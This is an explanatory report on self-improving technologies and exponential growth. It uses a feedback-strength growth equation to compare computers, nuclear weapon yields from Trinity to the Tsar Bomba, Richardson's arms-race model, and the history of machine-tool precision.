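# Self-improving technology and exponential growth: when better tools speed up the making of better tools

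## What it means for a technology to improve itself

A self-improving technology is one whose makers use each better version to make the next version better or sooner. Computers are the usual example. Engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, so a faster computer is also a better tool for designing computers. Nuclear weapons are the usual counterexample, because a more powerful bomb doesn't help anyone design the next one. The historian Harari (2023) draws this contrast in his talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, saying that "nukes cannot produce more powerful nukes", while artificial intelligence (AI) can produce more powerful AI.

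The contrast matters because it might change the shape of a growth curve. The best-known such curve in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a leading chip has doubled about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electronic switches from which engineers build digital circuits, and the law is named after Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel. This kind of growth is exponential, which means that the quantity rises by the same percentage each year and the time it takes to double, called the doubling time, stays constant. A doubling time of two years is growth of about 41% a year, or roughly a thousandfold in twenty years. Some people quote eighteen months instead, which would give a factor of about ten thousand over the same period. Moore's law describes the number of transistors, not their speed, although writers often use it for both.

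Computers help to design computers, and computers have improved exponentially for decades. Many people conclude that this feedback loop causes the exponential growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, attacked this view in a December 2008 essay, attributing a caricature of it to Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter. Tyler replied under the essay that he had never said those words but would happily defend the idea that each generation of computers speeds up the arrival of the next, and that Moore's law is the result. Whether his conclusion follows depends on how much the loop helps, and working that out takes some definitions and one equation.

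### Improving, copying, and improving the improver

Harari's verb "produce" can mean several things. The simplest is that a technology gets better. Bicycles, for example, have improved a great deal since 1900, but the improvements came from metallurgists, racers and engineers, and bicycles did little to speed up their work.

Some technologies copy themselves without improving. A computer worm, for example, is a program that spreads from machine to machine, and each infected machine goes on to infect others. The number of copies can grow exponentially until the worm runs out of vulnerable machines. On a graph, this growth looks much like self-improvement, but the ten-thousandth copy is the same program as the first.

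Some technologies can improve themselves, but only once. Yampolskiy (2015) recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have wanted software that improves itself since their field began. The simplest program that does so is an optimizing compiler. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can execute, and an optimizing compiler tries to make those instructions run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can write it in the language that it translates and then run it on its own code to produce a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same code produces no further improvement, because optimization changes how fast a program runs but not what it does, so the new compiler produces the same translation as the old one in less time.

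Speed would matter for a compiler with a time limit, because a faster version could search further for improvements before time ran out. Even then, the total gain may be limited. If the first pass makes the compiler 30% faster, and each later pass adds a third of what the previous one added, the gains are 30%, 10%, 3.3% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 45%, however many passes follow.

In this report, a technology counts as self-improving only if the gains keep coming. Sunehag (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses a similar criterion for AI in *From Grind to Grasp*. A system shows what he calls recursive gain when it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. His criterion is met only if such gains continue along a whole sequence of systems.

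The definition is still broad. It includes steel, which is used to build steelworks, and office chairs, which their designers sit on while working. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, remark that if self-improvement means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the term could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They prefer to speak of feedback loops, in which a system's output becomes a later input to the same system, and to ask how strong each loop is. This seems right, because most technologies have some loop, so checking for one is only a start.

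### The saver and the bond

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, explains the difference between one gain and repeated gains with a parable about money. A man earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. A friend urges him to invest and earn compound interest. He buys a ten-year bond for $10,000, which pays him $500 a year, and he spends the $500. He has used past earnings to raise his future earnings, and he thinks this is the loop his friend meant. But the interest doesn't compound, because he spends it instead of reinvesting it.

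His total earnings after t years were $100,000 × t before he bought the bond, and are $100,500 × t now. Both graphs are straight lines, the second half a percent steeper. The purchase raised his yearly income once and led to no further increases, as happened with the compiler's speed. Yudkowsky compares the self-optimizing compiler to the purchase of a single bond.

Interest compounds only if the investor reinvests some of it. Suppose an investor starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the payments. The holding then grows by 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, each year. It doubles in a little under eighteen years and reaches about $711,000 after fifty. If the investor spends every payment instead, the holding stays at $100,000 and continues to pay $5,000 a year.

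The parable has two intermediate savers who both seem to be doing the right thing. One buys a $100 bond every year, regardless of how much he earns. If he received a $10,000 windfall, he would still buy his $100 bond, and the extra money would make no lasting difference to his earnings. The other invests 0.1% of everything he receives, including the payments on his bonds. Yudkowsky grants that this man has a real loop, though an extremely weak one. His reinvested bond payments add 0.005% a year to his holding, and at that rate money takes about 14,000 years to double.

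### A better version in a sealed box

One way to test whether a technology improves itself is to suppose that its makers are given a better version than they can yet build, without being told how it works, and ask whether their own next version would come sooner. Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers receiving computers from ten years in the future in sealed black boxes, and he guessed that the engineers' pace of progress would hardly change.

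The seal is essential because an open device also serves as a blueprint, and a blueprint from the future would help the makers of anything, including bicycles. If weapons designers in 1950 had received a bomb from 1970 and been able to open the casing, they would have learned a great deal, and their next design would probably have come years earlier. With the casing shut, the bomb would not have helped them, because a bomb is not a tool for making bombs. A sealed computer would still help a design team, who could run their software on it without knowing anything about the circuits inside.

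One could also run the experiment in reverse, by replacing the engineers' current version with the one from ten years before and measuring how far they fall behind. For most industries nobody will ever carry out either experiment, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence: how much of the work uses the technology, how much of the delay has other causes, and what happened when a better version arrived. The answer also depends on how long one waits. A design team's new computers may change little in the first month and a good deal after two years, when the team has rewritten its software to use them.

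How much a technology speeds up its own improvement matters more than whether it does so at all. The feedback strength of a technology is the percentage by which its speed of improvement rises when the technology gets 1% better and outside inputs stay the same. Economists call this kind of ratio an elasticity. Outside inputs are the people, money, materials and other resources that the technology does not itself supply. If chips that were 1% better made chips improve 0.2% faster, with the same engineers and budget, the feedback strength would be 0.2. Speed here means the amount gained per year, measured in transistors or another unit, and not the percentage gained per year. Using the percentage would make the results below wrong.

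A loop usually runs through several steps. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its overall strength by multiplying the strengths of the steps along each route, then adding up the routes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a 1% faster chip lets a design team run its simulations 1% faster, that 1% faster simulations speed up design work as a whole by 0.3%, and that 1% faster design work speeds up chip improvement by 0.5%, since factories need new equipment as well as new designs. The strength of this route is 1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. Because the strengths are multiplied, one weak step can make the whole route weak even if the other steps are strong.

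Each advance also affects the next one without involving tools, by making it easier or harder. Earlier discoveries suggest new ones, which speeds up progress, but engineers tend to find the easy improvements first, which slows it down. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in the total as a separate loop. The sealed box leaves it out, because the engineers who receive the box know no more than before and face the same next problem. So a technology can do well in the experiment and still have a modest feedback strength overall, if the remaining improvements get harder about as fast as the tools get better.

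### Three shapes of growth

Let A be the level of the technology, f its feedback strength, and k a constant that stands for the outside inputs, which for the moment do not change. The speed of improvement is then

dA/dt = k A^f

where dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per year. If f is 0, the level of the technology has no effect on the speed, and A climbs in a straight line. If f is 1, a technology twice as good improves twice as fast. With f at 0.5 it improves only 1.4 times as fast, and with f at 1.5 about 2.8 times.

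Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k A^(f−1). When f is below one, the exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as the technology improves. When f is above one, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. When f equals one, A drops out and the growth rate stays at k.

Let A start at 1 and let k = 0.35 a year, which makes the doubling time in the middle case almost exactly the two years of Moore's law. The solution is A = [1 + (1 − f) k t]^(1/(1−f)) when f is not 1, and A = e^(kt) when f = 1. The results follow, with times in years.

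| Feedback strength f | Level after 5 years | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

When f is 0.5, growth is slower than exponential. The technology still improves by a larger amount each year than the year before, but each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out", which somewhat understates the growth, since A would be above 340 after a century.

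With f at 1.5, growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The level is 64 after five years, about 700 six months later, and infinite at about 5.7 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then, when some input that the loop does not improve limits growth.

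Yudkowsky gives an example of such a runaway, which he calls unrealistic. The chip researchers are themselves software running on the chips they design, and chip speed doubles with every eighteen months of research as the researchers experience it. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes nine calendar months, the third takes four and a half, and the total never gets past three years. If the sealed box held chips from six doublings ahead, the researchers would work 64 times as fast. The feedback strength is 2. Half of it comes from the faster researchers, and the other half comes from the big assumption that a given amount of research always yields the same percentage gain, however good chips already are. Yudkowsky adds that known physics does not allow infinite computation in finite time. He also says that if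 chips stopped improving for ten years of the researchers' time, their progress would stall for those ten years too, though the pause would be much shorter by the calendar.

The equation separates the pace of growth, which k sets, from its shape, which f sets, and people who call a loop "weak" may mean either. The saver who invests 0.1% of his income has a feedback strength of one on his reinvested payments, the same as any other bondholder. His wealth grows exponentially, but his k is so small that nobody would live long enough to notice.

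The value of f also depends on the choice of measure. If one engineer measures chips by the number of transistors and another by the square of that number, they will get different values of f, though they will agree about whether it is below, at or above one. But someone who uses a logarithmic measure, counting doublings instead of transistors, will see Moore's law as a straight line, with one doubling every two years, and will find no feedback at all. So anyone who claims that a technology is or is not accelerating needs to state which measure they are using.

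### Why a steady exponential needs an explanation

Exponential growth is natural for bonds because each bond pays the same amount, so twice as many bonds earn twice as much. This gives a feedback strength of one. The same is true of the computer worm, since two infected machines spread the program twice as fast as one. But when growth comes from better quality rather than greater numbers, there is no obvious reason for the feedback strength to be exactly one. A computer twice as good might make computers improve 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast.

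For growth to stay close to exponential over many doublings, f must be very close to one. With f at 0.9, the doubling time lengthens by only about 7% with each doubling, which would be hard to see in real data over three or four doublings. After twenty doublings (forty years at the pace of Moore's law), it would have quadrupled from two years to eight. With f at 1.1, it would have fallen to six months. For the doubling time to stay within about 10% of its original value through all twenty doublings, f would have to lie between roughly 0.993 and 1.007. Cunningham and colleagues call the exponential case a "knife-edge" for this reason. A loop working alone, with constant outside inputs, gives a steady exponential only if its strength is one, so a technology that keeps up a steady exponential for decades either has a loop strength very close to one by luck or has something else keeping its growth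 steady.

Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), published a few days before the essay with the bonds, draws a stronger conclusion. According to a summary on the LessWrong wiki, it argues that a process good at developing other processes should either go flat or explode when applied to itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. The equation supports half of this, since nothing keeps a loop near the edge. But a loop below the edge does not go flat. With f at 0.5, the first three doublings take 2.4, 3.3 and 4.7 years, which is the kind of human-scale progress Yudkowsky thought so improbable. The argument is much stronger against a forty-year exponential than against a decade or two of ordinary improvement.

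The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection under the essay on bonds. He wrote that recursion can be defined as growth that accelerates, which leaves open whether any given scenario is recursive, or as a loop of factors that each encourage the next, which leaves open whether the loop leads to acceleration. He pointed out that some such loops do not. Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither. He used "adding recursion" to mean taking a curve that depends on time and making its speed depend on its own level. Hanson's second definition is more useful for comparing technologies, because it lets us identify a loop from how people make the technology and measure the shape of the growth separately.

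The most likely thing to hold a growth curve straight is growth in the outside inputs. So far k has been constant, but for most technologies the number of engineers and the size of the budget have risen year after year. Let k grow at a steady rate n, and suppose that twice the inputs give twice the speed. (This is optimistic, since ten thousand researchers do not get through a century's work for a hundred researchers in one year.) The percentage growth rate is still k A^(f−1). For it to stay constant while f is below one, the growth in k must exactly make up for the drag from A, and this happens when A grows at the rate

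g = n / (1 − f).

If A is growing faster than g, the drag outweighs the new inputs and growth slows; if A is growing more slowly than g, the new inputs outweigh the drag and growth speeds up. The growth rate therefore moves toward g for any feedback strength below one, provided that the inputs keep growing, so steady growth doesn't depend on one exact feedback strength.

With f at 0.5 and inputs growing at 17.5% a year, A grows at 35% a year, the same as with f at exactly 1 and constant inputs (these are continuous rates, like k in the table). But if hiring and budgets were frozen, each doubling would take longer than the last in the first case, while growth would continue at 35% in the second. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on earlier measurements of research effort by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, put the feedback strength f well below 1 in industries from agriculture to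 semiconductors, and conclude that stable growth in these industries has required ever more research. They asked whether AI could be an exception and reach self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that speeds up even when outside inputs stay constant, which requires f above 1.

Sunehag points out that progress can accelerate over time even while comparable advances take more and more work, if society brings enough additional people, machines and shared knowledge to the task. This would not be self-improvement by his criterion, which requires each successor to make the next advance easier. The criterion requires f to be above one if comparable advances are equal percentage gains, but only above zero if they are equal absolute gains.

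The formula also covers the case of no loop, where the technology gives its makers no help. If f is zero and the inputs grow at 35% a year, A's growth again settles at 35% a year.

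## Nuclear weapons: fast improvement without a loop

Harari concluded from his contrast between nuclear weapons and AI that "we need to act quickly before AI gets out of our control". Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of digital technology, had made the same comparison a month earlier in a talk called *The AI dilemma*. Raskin repeated it in 2026 in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*: "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI". Harari later offered another contrast, which concerns who makes decisions and has no bearing on the shape of a growth curve. In *Café Economics* (2024), an interview in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, he said that an atom bomb could not decide whom to bomb, while AI can.

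The original contrast is true, but a technology without a loop can still improve quickly. In the first sixteen years of nuclear weapons, the power of the largest bomb grew faster than Moore's law.

### From Trinity to the Tsar Bomba

The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. American scientists exploded the first nuclear device, Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed it, the official yield was 18.6 kilotons until 1963 and 21 kilotons after that. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) estimated the yield at 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, from thirteen samples of trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert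 sand.

In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, later nicknamed the Tsar Bomba, with a yield of about 50 megatons. That was about 2,400 times Trinity's 21 kilotons, or 11.2 doublings in 16.3 years. The yield doubled about every seventeen months on average, and using either of the other two values for Trinity changes this by only a few weeks. At the pace of Moore's law, the yield would have risen about 280 times over the same period.

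Explosive power per unit of weight grew about as fast. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times the potency of TNT and the best of 1960 at 5 million times. That is about ten doublings in fifteen years, or one every eighteen months.

However, these doubling times are averages between two end points. The table adds some of the tests in between. Yields for the 1940s tests are from Atomic Archive's *United States' Nuclear Tests*, and those for later tests are from Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021).

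| Test | Date | Yield | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | July 1945 | 21 kilotons | |
| Largest of the Sandstone series | 1948 | 49 kilotons | 2.3 years |
| First large hydrogen device | November 1952 | 10 megatons | 0.6 years |
| Castle Bravo | March 1954 | 15 megatons | 2.3 years |
| Tsar Bomba | October 1961 | 50 megatons | 4.4 years |

More than two thirds of the doublings fall between 1948 and 1952. In those years American designers went from fission, which splits heavy nuclei, to fusion, which joins light ones. By the spring of 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a workable design in which radiation from a fission bomb (the primary) compresses a capsule of fusion fuel (the secondary). Before and after this step, yields grew more slowly than Moore's law. The growth was therefore mostly one very large jump, though it looks exponential if one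 plots only the first and last tests.

### Why the growth stopped

Designers knew of no upper limit on the yield of a single bomb, because they could link stages together, with each igniting a larger one. The weapon designer Ted Taylor recalled that the number of stages was in theory infinite (Wellerstein 2012, *In Search of a Bigger Boom*). In July 1954 Teller described a design for a 10,000-megaton bomb to the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. If yields had kept doubling every seventeen months after 1961, they would have reached that level in late 1972.

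Yield per kilogram has a physical limit, because nuclei can release only so much energy. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium would release roughly 18 kilotons, and a kilogram of fusion fuel can release about three times as much. Actual bombs yield less per kilogram because they also need a casing and other heavy parts, and they blow themselves apart before all their fuel has reacted. Grace's figure for 1960 amounts to about 5 kilotons per kilogram of bomb. An unsourced reader comment under Wellerstein's 2012 essay gives 6 kilotons per kilogram as the upper bound for hydrogen bombs. If that is right, only about a quarter of a doubling remained after ten doublings in fifteen years.

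The practical bound may have been somewhat higher. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Kennedy that a 100-megaton bomb would weigh about 30,000 pounds, or 7.3 kilotons per kilogram. Nobody built it, and by April 1963, Wellerstein reports, the laboratories expected only 3.1 kilotons per kilogram from the easiest very large bomb, which would weigh 35,000 pounds and yield 50 megatons.

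The armed forces also had little use for larger bombs. The radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the yield. In Wellerstein's example, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb therefore damages about 4.7 times the area, though Wellerstein, comparing the radii, calls it a little more than twice as damaging. Ten 10-megaton bombs would damage more than twice the area of one 100-megaton bomb, for about the same total weight, and would be much easier to carry. However, heat scales better than blast, and some American planners wanted very large bombs to destroy deep bunkers.

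Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought in 1954 that an easily deliverable 3-megaton warhead was enough for strategic purposes. Even Teller came to a similar view. He said in a recorded interview that making an already enormous bomb a thousand times bigger would hardly increase the destruction on the ground, because most of the extra energy would throw the same air into space faster. He added that smaller weapons that are easier to deliver can be more effective for military purposes.

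In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left them only underground tests. This ruled out tests of the largest bombs, because the fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of about three miles and the deepest mine is only two and a half miles deep. The Atomic Energy Commission advised that very high yields were the one area where it could learn little from underground testing.

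Yields then fell. Designers turned to warheads small enough to fit on submarines or to be grouped on a single missile, and the armed forces gradually retired most of the largest bombs. The most powerful American bomb ever deployed yielded about 25 megatons, while the largest in the arsenal in 2021 yielded 1.2. The combined yield of the American stockpile peaked at about 20,000 megatons in 1960, dropped below 5,000 in the early 1990s, and by Wellerstein's estimate was around 2,000 in 2021. Yield had stopped being a good measure of what the buyers wanted, so the decline doesn't mean that weapons design got worse.

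### What the designers had to work with

Nuclear weapons don't help engineers design better ones, so the work depended on other science and engineering. *The Trinity Papers*, Los Alamos National Laboratory's collection about the first nuclear test, has chapters on neutron calculations, plutonium metallurgy and radiochemistry, the study of radioactive elements. Soviet engineers relied on their machine shops in 1956, when they prepared a giant bomb that preceded the Tsar Bomba. Its casing was almost beyond the shops' capabilities, and they had to weld the front section together from 1,520 smaller pieces. Officials cancelled the bomb before testing it.

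Two young physicists, Yuri Trutnev and Yuri Babaev, then worked out a better way of transferring energy from the primary to the secondary. In 1961, designers used this idea and the old casing to make a bomb of the same size and weight with over twice the planned yield. A colleague concluded shortly before the test that it would not work. Andrei Sakharov, who led the project, disagreed but lacked the mathematical tools to prove his case, so he made some changes to the design with only days left. A more powerful bomb would not have helped with the welding, the new idea or the proof.

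The hydrogen bomb is a partial exception. Its primary is itself a nuclear bomb, so in a sense a nuclear weapon does help to produce a more powerful one. If each added stage multiplied the yield by ten and took designers equally long to add, yields would grow exponentially, with a feedback strength of one. Teller proposed a design of this kind, in which a 1,000-megaton device called Gnomon would ignite the 10,000-megaton Sundial. Neither was built, and the largest weapons the two countries built seem to have had three stages at most. The primary was also a component of the new weapon, not a tool for designing it, so it didn't speed up the physicists' calculations.

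Tests are another candidate for a loop, because the results of one explosion guide the next design. After Trinity, chemists compared the number of fissions in samples from the site with the plutonium left over to work out how efficiently the bomb had used its fuel. Designers also learned from Castle Bravo, which yielded more than they had expected. When both countries stopped testing from the end of 1958 until 1961, warhead innovation suffered, according to Wellerstein. Testing mattered a great deal, but a more powerful bomb does not make a test more informative. American designers never tested their 25-megaton bomb at full strength, and Seaborg thought that a test of no more than 10 megatons would be enough for a 100-megaton design. Knowledge accumulates from test to test, as it would for bridges or bicycles.

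A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it uses by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium. Its owners can save the surplus until they have enough to start a second reactor, and a fleet of breeders could in principle grow exponentially this way. This is copying, like the computer worm, since the second reactor is no better than the first. A country can also use the extra plutonium to make more bombs, but it would still have to work out how to make better ones.

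### The exponential inside the bomb

The explosion itself is an exponential process, and people sometimes confuse it with the history of the weapons. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. If two of them do on average, the number of fissions doubles with each generation, which lasts about ten billionths of a second. A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.6 × 10^24 nuclei, or roughly 2^81, so some eighty doublings would split them all in less than a millionth of a second.

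The chain reaction has a feedback strength of one, because twice as many neutrons cause twice as many fissions. But the loop lasts only until the bomb flies apart, and nothing from it carries over to the next bomb, whose chain reaction has to start again from a few neutrons. So something other than the chain reaction caused the doublings that took seventeen months on average.

Grace makes this distinction to clarify an analogy. Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium in which little happens until it reaches a critical size and the reaction suddenly accelerates. The comparison is about the reaction in a single pile, not how quickly weapons improved, and Grace warns readers against taking the abrupt arrival of nuclear weapons as evidence that AI will arrive abruptly.

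She thinks the need for a critical mass, which rules out small, feeble atomic bombs, explains very little of the abrupt arrival of nuclear weapons. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938. Even if the power of nuclear explosives had risen gradually over the next seven years, that would have been about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, but chemical ones. She attributes the jump to the move to a source of energy on a completely different scale, with no alternatives in between.

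### A loop through the rival's fear

Nuclear weapons did belong to a feedback loop of another kind, which ran through governments. In the 1930s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote down a pair of equations for an arms race. Let x and y be the yearly arms spending of two rival countries. Then

dx/dt = a y − m x + g

dy/dt = b x − n y + h

The constants a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, while m and n measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds each country back. The terms g and h stand for grievances, which lead a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons.

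Suppose the first country permanently raises its spending by one unit. If nothing else changes, the second country settles at a level b/n units higher. The first country then adds a/m units for each unit of that increase, so a full round of responses multiplies the original increase by ab/(mn). If ab is smaller than mn, each round is smaller than the last and spending settles down, but if ab is larger, the rounds get bigger and spending grows without limit.

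For example, suppose both countries' spending starts at 100, with m and n at 0.2 and g and h at 5. If a and b are 0.1, each country's spending falls towards 50, reaching about 68 after ten years. If a and b are 0.3, it rises to about 358 after ten years and 1,058 after twenty, and its growth rate approaches 10% a year. The two cases differ only in how strongly each side reacts to the other. The equations have no term for what the weapons can do, and Richardson fitted them to European military budgets from before the First World War, when the weapons were rifles and battleships.

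Wellerstein's history has several examples of this kind of reaction. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, led to the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Soviet designers later said that May 1960 speculation in the foreign press about gigantic bombs had partly inspired the Tsar Bomba. After the Soviet Union resumed testing and announced its giant bomb, scientists at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, wrote that Soviet high-yield tests had revived interest in such weapons. In 1962 a scientist at Sandia, a laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts, remarked that the military would like a few very large bombs "even though no known targets justify such weapons".

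In the growth equation, the arms race raised k, the outside inputs, and left the feedback strength f near zero. But growing inputs can't account for most of the rise in yields, because neither budgets nor the number of physicists grew anything like 2,400 times. Fear made governments pay for the search for a hydrogen bomb, and that search led to a design that multiplied yields within a few years. Richardson's model explains how a race starts better than how it ends. In the model, a runaway race with fixed constants never stops, yet American megatonnage peaked in 1960 while the rivalry continued for another three decades. The reactions, the costs or the kind of weapon each side wanted must have changed.

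### The computers that the bombs paid for

One reply to Harari's contrast is that nuclear weapons helped start a loop in another technology, computing. The US Army had ordered ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, but the first large problem run on it was a hydrogen bomb calculation for Los Alamos. The laboratory then built its own computer, MANIAC, and for decades the weapons laboratories were among the main buyers of the fastest machines. Engineers later used computers to design better computers, much as private industry had taken up machine tools from government armouries in the nineteenth century.

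This reply is partly right, because a technology without a loop can still create demand for one that has a loop. Faster computers also helped physicists design weapons. But governments paid for the computers because they wanted bombs, and doubling a bomb's yield did not double the money for computers. Weapons designers have also had faster and faster computers since the Tsar Bomba test in 1961, yet nobody has tested a bomb that large again.

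## Machine tools: a real loop that runs slowly

A machine tool is a power-driven machine that cuts or shapes metal. On a lathe the metal spins against a cutter, and on a milling machine the cutter spins instead. A boring machine widens a rough hole and makes it round and straight, while a grinding machine finishes surfaces with an abrasive wheel. The companies that build these machines use the same kinds of machines to make the parts. The Japanese maker Matsuura, for example, machines its own components and says a machine tool has roughly 20,000 parts.

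Machine tools therefore pass the sealed-box test that nuclear weapons fail. Mechanics in an 1850 workshop could have used a grinding machine from 1900 to make better parts for their own next machine, even without understanding its design. Machine tools are the oldest clear case of self-improvement in industry, going back more than two centuries, but their accuracy has improved much more slowly than computer chips have.

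### How a machine makes a part more accurate than itself

A lathe with crooked guides cuts crooked parts. If machine tools were made only by copying earlier ones, each generation would have the errors of the last plus some new ones, so the machines would get worse. Any improvement in accuracy has to come from something other than copying.

In 1775 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson ordered one of James Watt's steam engines to pump the bellows for his furnaces. The engine arrived with gaps of up to half an inch between the piston and the cylinder, according to *Digression 1*, a history of precision manufacturing from Works in Progress. Wilkinson bored the cylinder with a technique he had developed for cannon and cut the gaps to a twentieth of an inch. In earlier boring mills, the cutter sat on the unsupported end of a bar, which sagged and let the cutter follow the bumps in the rough casting.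 Wilkinson passed the bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends, which kept the cutter on a straight line. Carlsson (1983), in *The Machine Tool Industry*, thinks that without this machine Watt's engine would probably have been too inefficient to be practical.

Flat surfaces posed a harder problem. Most machine tools need flat guides, and a workshop without a flat surface has nothing to check a new one against. Mechanics solved this with three iron plates. *Reference Planes*, a set of lecture slides, credits the engineer Joseph Whitworth with the method and dates it to 1830. Whitworth had worked for the London toolmaker Henry Maudslay. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) partly credits Maudslay with inventing the surface plate, the flat slab that workshops use as a reference.

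*Iron Plates With True Flat Surfaces*, from the workshop-advice collection Wrinkles and Recipes, gives the steps. The mechanic planes three plates, A, B and C, then coats A with a very thin film of red pigment and oil and presses B against it. The pigment marks where the plates touch. The mechanic files down the marked spots and repeats the process until A and B fit all over, then files C to fit A. Two plates can fit perfectly without being flat if one is hollow and the other bulges, so the mechanic then tries B against C. If A is hollow, B and C both bulge and touch only in the middle. If A bulges, B and C are both hollow and touch only at the edges. (The recipe reverses these two cases.) The mechanic corrects the plates and repeats the comparisons, finishing with a hand scraper, until every pair fits.

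Some algebra shows why this works. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three plates above a true plane at points that meet. A and B fit if a + b = 0, and A and C fit if a + c = 0. Then b and c both equal −a, so b + c = −2a, and B fits C only if a is zero. If A is hollow by 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), B and C each bulge by 10 micrometres. The gap at the edges between B and C is then 20 micrometres, twice the error in each plate, which makes the error easier to see. But every pair can still fit if all three plates have the same slight twist, like a propeller blade, so the mechanic also has to give one plate a quarter turn and compare again.

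The method needs no flat object to start with, and it works even with a poor planing machine. Once mechanics had flat plates, they could use them to check the guides of better planing machines and lathes.

Around 1800 Maudslay built an all-metal lathe for cutting screws. Gears linked the spinning workpiece to the lead screw, the long screw that moves the cutter along, so the cutter advanced a fixed distance with each turn and cut a regular thread. But any error in the lead screw reappeared in the new thread, including when the mechanic was making a new lead screw.

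Averaging reduces some of these errors. If a long, slightly yielding nut grips 25 threads at once, its position depends on the average of all 25. Averaging divides independent errors by roughly the square root of their number, so the nut's error would be about a fifth of a single thread's. But averaging doesn't correct a screw whose threads are all slightly too long. The mechanic has to compare that screw with a standard of length and build in a correction. If the cutter should advance 2 millimetres per turn but has gone 0.01 millimetres too far after 50 turns, turning the nut back by 1/200 of a turn, or 1.8 degrees, over that distance cancels the error. A lever can do this automatically as it follows a specially filed strip along the lathe. Scott and Forbes (2012), in *Mathematics for modern precision engineering*, include averaging and error compensation among the ways mathematics still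 helps engineers control geometry.

### Measuring more finely than the machine can cut

Mechanics can correct only errors they can detect. Whitworth built a measuring machine around a screw with 20 threads to the inch. A wheel with 200 teeth turned the screw, and one full turn of a dial with 250 divisions moved the wheel by one tooth. Each division therefore stood for a millionth of an inch (1/20 × 1/200 × 1/250). Measurement was part of the loop because mechanics could use a well-made screw to check the next one.

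Factories also needed gauges, hardened steel pieces that show whether a part is the right size. At the Harpers Ferry armoury in Virginia, John Hall used 63 of them in three sets to make rifles with interchangeable parts. Workers had one set and inspectors another, and when the two sets gave different results, Hall's staff checked both against a master set.

According to Swyt (1992), in *Challenges to NIST in Dimensional Metrology*, a factory's measurements should be at least four times finer than the tolerance, the amount by which a dimension may differ from the design. A common rule is ten times finer. The reference measurements at NIST, the American national standards laboratory, should be finer again by the same factor, which makes them 16 to 100 times finer than the tolerance. In the 1970s NIST could measure to 1 micrometre, enough for factories working to tolerances of 20 micrometres.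 It used the same measuring machine throughout the 1980s, while tolerances fell to 7.5 micrometres, and it fell behind what industry needed.

Modern makers of telescope mirrors still follow the logic of the three plates. A diamond cutter or grinding wheel first shapes a one-metre mirror to within about a micrometre. Engineers then map the remaining errors with a laser, and a polishing tool spends longer on the high spots, which brings the error below 0.1 micrometres, or 100 nanometres (Shore, *Fabrication and uses of Ultra-Precision Surfaces*). A beam of ions removes still finer errors. The largest mirrors go through repeated rounds of measurement and local correction (Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa, 2019, *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision*). Each mirror in the newest machines that print chip patterns has to be accurate to about 0.1 nanometres.

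### How fast accuracy improved

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi published a chart that tracked the best accuracy machining could achieve over time and projected it forward. It has separate lines for normal machining on conventional machine tools, precision machining with tools such as diamond cutters, and ultraprecision processing, which removes or adds material almost atom by atom. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the Moore's law of machining.

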